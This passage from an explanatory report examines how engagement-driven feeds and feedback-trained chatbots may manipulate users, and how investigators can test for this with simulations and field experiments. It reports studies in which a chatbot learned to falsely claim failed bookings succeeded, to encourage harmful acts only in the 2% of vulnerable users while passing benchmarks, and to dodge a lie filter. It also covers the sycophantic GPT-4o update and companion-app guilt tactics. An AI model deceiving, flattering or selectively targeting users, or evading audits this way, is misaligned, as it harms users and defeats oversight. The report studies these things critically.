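An investigator should therefore ask a company for its training formula, and also which figures it uses to choose between two versions in a product test, how long the test lasts, and how often it retrains the model on the behaviour of people the model has already influenced. The answers may have changed recently. Carroll and colleagues note that several platforms have considered training for long-term results, partly to reduce clickbait. This could well reduce clickbait, but the system could also learn to favour post B.

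### Simulated feeds that learned to change their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans went on to ask whether a system would act on the incentive. By their standard, it does if it makes even one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change people's preferences. No one can create that condition with real users, so they simulated it.

Their recommender showed each simulated user 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point per click. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The simulated users, modelled on research on polarisation, became keener on their own side whenever they saw articles from the opposing one. The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on.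 In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which few of them clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click. Right-wing users got the reverse, and centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, got centrist articles.

The researchers built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the simulation doesn't show whether real readers respond that way. It does show that an ordinary learning method will find such an effect and use it, even when the gain is small. A crude policy that sampled sources at random for a third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked one did about as well. A company may therefore be wrong to assume that its system will manipulate people only when the gains are large.

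Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure how much a feed changes people's tastes. Their simulated users drifted towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, and some tastes made users more predictable and so more profitable. The researchers scored each recommender's choices against three sets of tastes: those users had at that moment, those they had started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They called the changes under random recommendations "natural" preference shifts.

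| Simulated recommender | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by original tastes | Score by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that looked only at engagement would choose the unpenalised planner, which gets 31% more engagement than the short-sighted system. But judged by the preferences users had at the start, what it showed them had no value. The penalty corrects this, with a loss of engagement that the researchers call slight. Engagement with the penalty is only 8% below the short-sighted system's, but it is 30% below the unpenalised planner's, which a company might not consider slight.

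They then tried to estimate the shifts from logs alone. A model trained on simulated records of what users saw and chose predicted how tastes would move under a new recommender. Its estimates for the three scores added up to 8.91 for the unpenalised planner and 14.87 for the penalised one, while the true totals were 6.33 and 16.05. The model ranked the planners correctly but understated the gap between them. In principle a company could do the same with its own records before releasing a feed. It would have to assume a rule for how people choose among posts given their tastes, and to justify assuming that a random feed leaves people in their natural state. The researchers also say that they picked a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive. Field experiments would be needed to test whether real feeds change people's tastes.

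### Chatbots trained on a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a comparable experiment on a language model. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

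Most real users would not reward that, so the researchers repeated the second setting with only 2% of users rewarding it and the rest preferring sound advice. The chatbot learned to use the background information it had about each user to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged the 2% while advising everyone else properly. The descriptions of the vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed those hints. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

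Averages hide this kind of targeting. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful encouragement in 90% of its conversations with vulnerable users, who make up 2% of the total. The overall rate is 1.8%. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have about a 16% chance of finding no harmful ones. An auditor who wrote test questions without the details that mark a user as vulnerable might never find one. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that their most harmful models often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, and the differences disappeared when 2% of users were vulnerable.

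The obvious remedies did not work well. Even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations, though they improved the benchmark scores. When a second language model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings. It learned instead to talk users out of travelling with questions that a filter for lies would miss, such as whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

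All of this happened with simulated users, and the researchers concede that one of their other settings was unrealistic. They cite Wen and others for evidence from real people. That study found that training on human ratings could make a model better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers were right.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

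The version had done well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release it based on the users' response.

OpenAI's account mentions only "usage patterns", but press reports are more specific. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, whereas The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the version too sycophantic. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to a favourable product test than to the doubts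 of people who had talked to the model. A company can leave time spent out of its training formula and still choose between versions by how often people return, so OpenAI's statement, quoted earlier, that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT would not rule this out.

The episode is strong evidence about incentives, but its causes are hard to separate. OpenAI released changes to feedback, memory and the freshness of its data together, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. To find out, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differed only in that signal. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on such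 signals hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. People preferred them for some other reason, which could equally have been clearer writing or flattery.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when a user takes flattering advice, regrets it and later says so, but it may not help when a user grows attached. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, devoted users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) put their number at perhaps 100,000, or 0.1% of daily users. Some may simply have liked a warm conversational partner and others may have come to depend on one, but both groups would presumably report high long-term satisfaction.

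### What a diagram can miss

Finding an incentive is a reason to run a test but can't replace it, because a system may never act on the incentive. For example, a stronger incentive may counteract it, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't show which of two incentives is stronger.

Two careful investigators may also draw different diagrams of the same feed. One might use a single circle for the runner's interest in running, while the other might use separate circles for her curiosity and her worry about injury. Only the second diagram would let an investigator ask whether the feed profits from the worry. Carroll and colleagues point out that the boundaries between a person's beliefs and preferences are unclear, and that a system may represent people in ways that match neither diagram. Investigators can't remove this problem, but they can publish their diagrams with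 a reason for every arrow, so that critics can dispute specific arrows.

A diagram also misses manipulation that a language model copied from its training text without being rewarded for it. Comparing the same model before and after reward training can separate copied habits from rewarded ones. When Williams and colleagues did this with political questions, the model already agreed with users a good deal before the feedback training, and agreed more afterwards, even with extreme views. They considered it unsettled how much sycophancy overall comes from reward training, and researchers were still studying its origins in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Outsiders seldom have the earlier model, but they can still test how the released one behaves. This is useful because a guilt trip copied from a novel works on users just as well as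 one learned through reward.

### Choosing a test for each business

For each business, the table lists the manipulation its rewards would favour and a test that does not depend on the company's own measure of success.

| Business | What it rewards | Manipulation this would favour | Company figure that would hide it | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | Clicks, replies, watch time | Provoking or worrying people so that they stay | Time spent, replies, daily users | Randomly assign people to the ranked feed or a chronological one, then compare their opinions and ask what they wanted to see |
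| Advertising | Clicks and purchases, combined with the advertiser's bid | False claims, false urgency, aiming at people in a weak position | Click rate, extra sales | Randomly show or withhold the advertisement, check its claims, and ask buyers what they believed and whether they regret buying |
| Subscription chatbot | Ratings, choices between answers, renewals | Flattery, agreeing with false beliefs, concealing failures | Satisfaction scores, renewals | Ask the same question while stating different opinions, and check the answers against the facts |
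| Companion app | Long conversations, return visits, subscriptions and purchases | Guilt when people try to leave, encouragement of dependence | Conversation length, return visits | Label its replies to many goodbyes, then randomly assign users to emotional or plain ones |
| Advertising-funded chatbot | Clicks on advertisements, sales, continued use | Steering people towards a sponsor, leaving out better or cheaper options | Click rate, sales, satisfaction scores | Make the same request with and without a sponsor and compare the recommendations |

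The second column is partly inference. X has published how its feed combines predictions, and OpenAI has described its reward signals in outline, but companion app companies disclose very little, so their entry is based mainly on how they make money and how their apps visibly behave. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of such apps, found that Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens and has it respond warmly when the user buys it something. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found guilt and similar tactics in 37% of 1,200 farewells. Both findings are consistent with an incentive to keep people talking and paying, but neither shows what the companies trained their models on.

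Some products belong in two rows. ChatGPT sells subscriptions and now carries advertisements, so it needs both the test for flattery and the test for sponsors. Passing one is little evidence of passing the other, because a chatbot can contradict its users whenever they are wrong and still send them to a sponsor's shop.

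## Testing whether a feed changes users' opinions and behaviour

To find out whether a ranked feed changes what people think, an investigator has to give a different feed to some randomly chosen users and question everyone afterwards. Researchers have run several large experiments like this since 2020, and the results seem to conflict. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that X's feed changed some political opinions. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found no such effect on Facebook or Instagram. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared.

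### Choosing the baseline

The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Many platforms already offer one, and nobody has to justify what goes at the top. But it isn't neutral. When Guess and colleagues moved people to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election, those people saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. If opinions had changed, it would have been hard to tell which of these differences was responsible.

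The two feeds on X also contain different posts. The "Following" tab shows only posts by accounts the user follows, whereas "For you" adds posts by other accounts and hides some by followed ones. Comparing the tabs therefore measures the combined effect of selecting and ranking posts. To test ranking alone, an investigator would need a baseline with the same posts in another order.

The right baseline depends on the decision the test will inform. A regulator who might require platforms to offer a chronological feed should compare the ranked feed with a chronological one. A regulator who wants to know how Facebook as a whole affects people needs a comparison group that stays off it. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation.

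### Getting control of the feed

The platform can change its feeds more thoroughly than anyone else can, including on phones, and it has complete records of what everyone saw. It can also refuse to take part in research, or steer it towards questions it likes. Michael Wagner, the independent rapporteur for Meta's 2020 election project, called the project's studies rigorous, but Iyer reports that Wagner also thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

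If a platform lets users choose their feed, researchers can pay volunteers to keep to one setting. Researchers don't need the platform's permission for this, but they can test only the feeds it offers, and they have to trust the volunteers not to change the setting.

A browser extension, a small program added to a web browser, gives researchers more freedom. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) built one that fetched the posts a platform was about to show, sent their text to the researchers' server, and displayed the list that came back, with posts reordered, removed or added. For the control group, the server returned the posts unchanged. Every list came back after half a second, so neither group's feed was slower than the other's. The extension worked only on computers, but most people read social media on phones.

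*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) recommends running experiments on open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build working feeds and moderation services. Researchers can study live users there without a company's cooperation, although findings about Bluesky's users may not hold for Facebook's.

### Running the experiment

Before assigning anyone to a feed, the investigator should ask which feed people already use, and then randomise separately among the users of each, because switching a ranked feed on can have a different effect from switching it off.

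Researchers also need a record of what each group saw. Without one, a null result could mean that the feed has no influence or that the two feeds were nearly identical. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, removed posts by sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods, and found no effect on attitudes. But *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, puts the removal at about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day, which is too small a change to expect much effect.

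The survey has to include opinions that could plausibly change during the study. A view on this month's news might shift in weeks, whereas party loyalty builds up over years. Specific questions can also detect changes that general ones miss. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the ranking had no measurable effect on well-being. The Facebook researchers suggested asking people about specific experiences instead. The investigator should also register her main questions in advance. If she tests ten unrelated outcomes and uses the usual 5% threshold for each, she has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

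Finally, the researcher has to follow up with everyone, including people who lose interest. If the people who hate the new feed quit, the results from those who remain will make it look better than it was. In the X experiment, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues recalculated their effects under pessimistic assumptions about who had left and concluded that the dropouts did not explain the results. A further survey some months after everyone's feed returned to normal would show whether any change lasted. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues reported such a survey, so their results describe people who were still using the assigned feed.

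### Seven weeks on X

Gauthier and colleagues didn't need X's cooperation because users can already choose between the two tabs. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on their assigned feed and returning for a second survey about seven weeks later, and 4,965 completed that survey.

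Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% the chronological one. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched with those who stayed, which gives the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among people who started on the algorithmic feed gives the effect of turning it off. The table shows both effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the effect of turning the algorithm on. For the opinion questions, a positive number means a more conservative answer or, on Ukraine, a more pro-Kremlin one.

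| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of and engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current news | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
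| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, didn't move in either direction. None of the effects of turning the algorithm off was statistically significant.

About 25% of those who turned the algorithm on thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of 5.5 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 10.2). Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. The shifts seemed to come mainly from Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

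A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for participants who agreed to run it. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts by news organisations, 27% more posts by political activists, 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts.

### From the feed assigned to the feed used

The 5.5-point difference is between the groups the researchers assigned to each feed, whether or not people used the feed they were assigned. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat effect. Grouping people by assignment keeps the two groups comparable, because people who ignore instructions probably differ from people who follow them. But it tends to understate the effect of the feed itself, since some people in each group didn't use their assigned feed.

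In the second survey, 85.4% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Gauthier and colleagues published this rate for the whole sample. Assume that it applies equally to both groups, and that everyone else used the other feed throughout. Then out of every 1,000 people assigned to the algorithm, 854 used it, and so did 146 of every 1,000 assigned to the chronological feed. The groups differ by 708 algorithm users per 1,000. If the feed people used accounts for the whole 5.5 points, its effect on those who would have used whichever feed the researchers gave them is

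5.5 ÷ (0.854 − 0.146) = 5.5 ÷ 0.708 ≈ 7.8 points.

The interval widens by the same factor, to between 1.1 and 14.4 points, so the correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain.

Everyone in this comparison had chosen the chronological feed before the study, so those assigned to stay on it might all have done so. If they did, and 85.4% of those assigned to switch actually switched, the divisor is 0.854 and the effect is 6.4 points. Because the estimate depends on compliance in each group, investigators should publish the groups' compliance rates separately, and preferably observe compliance directly. The researchers could see which feed participants with the extension were using, and 89% were on the one they were assigned.

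### What 600 people per group can reveal

Only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, 580 in one group and 626 in the other. With 600 people in each group, chance alone typically moves the difference between their averages by √(1/600 + 1/600) ≈ 0.058 standard deviations, a quantity called the standard error. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. For that, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error: 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 so that it does so four times in five. The smallest effect that such an experiment can reliably detect is therefore

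2.8 × 0.058 ≈ 0.16 standard deviations.

For a yes-or-no question to which 20% would otherwise answer yes, that is about 6.5 percentage points. The reported shifts of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations and the 5.5 points on Trump are all below these limits.

The researchers did better than this simple formula predicts because they adjusted for what participants were like beforehand, which removes some of the random variation. Their interval for all the policy and news questions together implies a standard error of roughly 0.043, and so a limit of about 0.12. The effect they found was also 0.12. For the Trump questions, the limit calculated the same way is about 0.11, and the estimated effect was 0.08.

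An experiment with this little statistical power tends to overestimate the effects it detects. With a standard error of about 0.038, an estimate on the Trump questions had to exceed roughly 0.075 to count as significant. If the true effect was only 0.05, any significant positive result would have been at least about one and a half times too large. Gauthier and colleagues did no sample-size calculation beforehand, and the number of participants depended on their budget. The combined result is still fairly strong evidence that the algorithm moved opinions, because a difference that large would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand if the algorithm had no effect. The size of the shift is much less certain than its direction. To detect an effect of 0.08 reliably without any adjustment, a new experiment would need about 2,450 people in each group.

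Turning the algorithm off had no effect. That comparison included 3,759 people, about three times as many as the other comparison, so a small sample can't explain the result.

### Why switching a feed off proves little

The accounts people followed may explain this. Gauthier and colleagues examined who was followed by 2,387 participants who shared their usernames. Those who turned the algorithm on became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative political activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

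Suppose "For you" shows our runner a post by a man who thinks stretching is useless, and she follows him. If she later moves to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts. A researcher who surveys her before and after the move may find no change in her opinion of stretching, because the algorithm changed it a year ago. That result wouldn't mean the algorithm had no effect on her. An experiment that switches a feed off can measure only the effect the feed was still having on people it had already influenced.

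This explanation is plausible but unproven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but people who seek out a chronological feed might differ in ways no survey recorded, such as how much they like to be in control. No one in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again. A direct test would turn it on for several thousand chronological users, wait seven weeks, switch a random half back, and survey everyone again a few months later.

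### The dispute over Meta's experiments

Guess and colleagues tested only the switch away from the algorithmic feed. For three months from late September 2020, they gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Other experiments in the same project did not change attitudes either. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes one in which researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

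All of these participants were already using Meta's feeds, so the X result is a reason not to treat the null results as proof that the feeds had never influenced them. Iyer notes two other possible explanations, that three months may be too short and that people with chronological feeds still saw posts by friends whose own feeds used the algorithm.

The control group's feed also changed during the experiment, temporarily showing less misinformation. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking, known as "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. In a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about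 24% after the election.

We can roughly estimate how much this matters. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy posts was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed had 100 such posts, the algorithmic feed had about 59. Undoing a 24% cut would raise that to 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. Facebook's algorithmic feed would still have fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, but 22% fewer instead of 41%. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the measures covered only part of the experiment, the two groups of researchers defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge in election falsehoods may have hidden some of the measures' effect.

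In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Jackson (2024) writes that Guess and colleagues stand by their results. Jackson helped to write a leaked congressional memo that describes 12 of the 63 measures. One measure reduced a post's reach in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that it contained hate speech or incitement. Meta withdrew several of the measures around the start of December, with weeks of the experiment still to run, so the control group's feed changed at least twice.

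The objection is strongest against the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation. It is weaker against the finding of no effect on attitudes, since Bagchi and colleagues had no data on what anyone believed. That finding shows that regular users' opinions did not detectably change when they moved from an unusually clean ranked feed to a chronological one. Platforms do not publish a log of their ranking changes, and Gauthier and colleagues admit that X could have altered its algorithm during their study without their knowledge. An investigator working with a company should have the agreement require a dated list of changes. Even with that list, the result will become dated as platforms change. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the 2020 experiment came before Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in 2021.

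### Changing the ranking itself

Researchers can also leave the algorithm on and alter what it promotes. In a 2025 study in Science, Piccardi and others used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. According to Stray and colleagues, ten days with fewer such posts near the top narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

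Stray and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months. One ranking promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added posts from reliable news sources across the political spectrum. On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on the warmth scale. Participants felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly less warm towards their own.

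A reliable test for an effect that small would need more than 20,000 people per group, according to the simple formula. Stray and colleagues gained precision by surveying the same people repeatedly and combining all five rankings, but only 3,739 people answered the final survey. They also tested ten main outcomes, and the polarisation result was only just significant at the 5% level, so on its own it would be weak evidence. It is more convincing because all five rankings had effects in the same direction and Piccardi and others had found something similar.

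Stray and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in polarisation compared with ordinary feeds. Someone who took the friendlier ranking as the baseline could equally say that ordinary feeds made people slightly more polarised.

The new rankings made people slightly less hostile, but measuring time spent would not have revealed this. People used Facebook for 0.37 minutes less per day and X for 0.32 minutes more. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mostly under the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes.

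### Effects across a whole network

An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people doesn't change what millions of others post. If a platform rewarded outrage and politicians responded by writing angrier posts, both the treatment and control groups would read them, and comparing the groups would not reveal this effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials are better suited to measuring outcomes in separate individuals than outcomes that arise from people affecting each other, such as the polarisation of a society.

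In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated replacing Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Their model estimates which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, based on what similar users have shared and how often each account posts, and then which of those posts the user will share. They fitted it to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. With the chronological feed, simulated users shared posts from a wider range of accounts in every month, and the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlapped more. An experiment like that of Guess and colleagues would miss this, because it measures each person's attitudes and not how audiences overlap.

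The simulation is a reason to look for network effects in real life, but it can't establish them. Its monthly estimates of audience separation correlated only moderately with the real figures (0.61) and were consistently too high. The model also assumes that the algorithm shows people what similar users share, which would tend to keep audiences apart, so it is unsurprising that removing the algorithm brought them together. The model counts shares and doesn't include opinions. A platform could run a better test by switching the feed for everyone in some randomly chosen regions and comparing those regions with the rest.

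### From influence to manipulation

These experiments can establish that a feed influenced people, but they provide little evidence about covertness, intent or harm.

The X experiment offers only a hint about whether a feed can influence people without their noticing. Participants knew which feed they were using, but the researchers don't report asking whether they noticed its political slant. The slant would have been hard to see, since about 34% of the political posts in the algorithmic feed were conservative, against 31% in the chronological one. An investigator could ask people to estimate that share and compare their answers with the extension's record. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested awareness more directly by showing 585 people screenshots of a Reddit feed with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth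 place cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%, yet participants rarely mentioned position as a reason. This is good evidence that ranking can direct attention without people realising it. It doesn't show that ranking changes opinions the same way, and position had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was.

Intent is even harder to establish. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts, but that could be a side effect of favouring popular ones. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. An investigator would need the company's internal records to learn whether anyone wanted the slant, or saw it in a product test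 and kept it.

Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, and a new opinion isn't a harm in itself. Factual questions would help assess harm, because calling a false belief a harm is easier to defend than calling a change in priorities one. An investigator could check claims about Ukraine that appeared more often in one feed, then ask both groups whether the claims are true. She would also have to ask whether people wanted a feed like this, because a survey of their political opinions doesn't measure that.

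## Testing whether a feed works against what its users want

Suppose our runner spent 20 minutes a day on her feed in January and 40 in June. The company will count this as a success, and it may be right, because she may have found local runners whose posts she loves. Or she may open the app to check one message, look up half an hour later and wish she had gone to bed. The company's log would look the same in both cases, so an investigator needs evidence of what she wants.

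### Why a longer session can mean two things

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

Their model splits each user into two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next post whenever the current one tempts it. The planning self decides whether to open the app, but once inside it gets a say only when a post fails to tempt. Four numbers describe what happens:

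- q is the chance, after each post, that the planning self still wants another.
- p is the chance that a post tempts the impulsive self to continue.
- v is the average value of a post while the planning self is still interested. After that, posts are worth nothing to it.
- w is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time a post takes.

On average, then:

posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

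net benefit = (v − w)/(1 − q) − w × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts she wanted, and the second covers those she read because she couldn't stop. In this example, v is 3, w is 1, and the company tries two changes to the feed.

| Feed | q | p | Posts read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
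| Posts that are harder to put down | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |

Both changes double the session, but one doubles the benefit and the other halves it. The company sees only the number of posts read. If it makes the posts even harder to put down, sessions grow to 15 posts and the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that, she is better off never opening the app, so in this example she deletes it just after her engagement peaks.

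Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to make its users happy, so in their model it can harm them without bad intent. If posts become more enjoyable as they become harder to put down, the user may gain from both, up to a point. The most debatable assumption is that the planning self's preferences are the real ones, because someone who plans to read about economics and ends up enjoying football clips may have made a bad plan.

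### Asking people which posts they want

The most direct test is to show people posts and ask whether they want to see posts like them. Researchers call the answers *stated preferences*, as opposed to *revealed preferences*, which they infer from behaviour such as clicks. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

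People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection was also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. So it increased use while choosing political tweets that people said they wanted less.

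The researchers then built a third feed from each person's highest-rated tweets. It was less angry and less partisan, largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want could therefore make their feeds more one-sided. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and few of these may have been civil ones from opponents.

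In another version of the test, people state their values in advance. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people turn values such as caring, novelty and achievement up or down, and used a language model to re-rank their own X feeds accordingly. The new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In blind comparisons, people could recognise the feed built on their values, though less easily when they had adjusted several at once. The low tau shows that X was not already ranking by those values, but not that people would be happier with the new feed, because ranking posts by the length of their words might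 also give a tau near zero.

Both methods rely on people knowing what they want and saying so. To sound respectable, someone may tell a researcher that she dislikes angry political posts. The researcher could check by offering her a setting that hides such posts and seeing whether she leaves it on.

### Offering people a limit

Economists have used a similar idea to study self-control. A person who spends longer on an app than she wants to may choose to limit tomorrow's use, and even pay for the limit, while someone who is happy with her use has little reason to do either.

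For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit on the spot, so they were held to what they had chosen earlier.

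Setting limits was optional, but 78% of participants who had access to them set limits that restricted their use and kept using them to the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group with access used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a 16% reduction. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for another three weeks of access to the limits. The control group repeatedly underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day.

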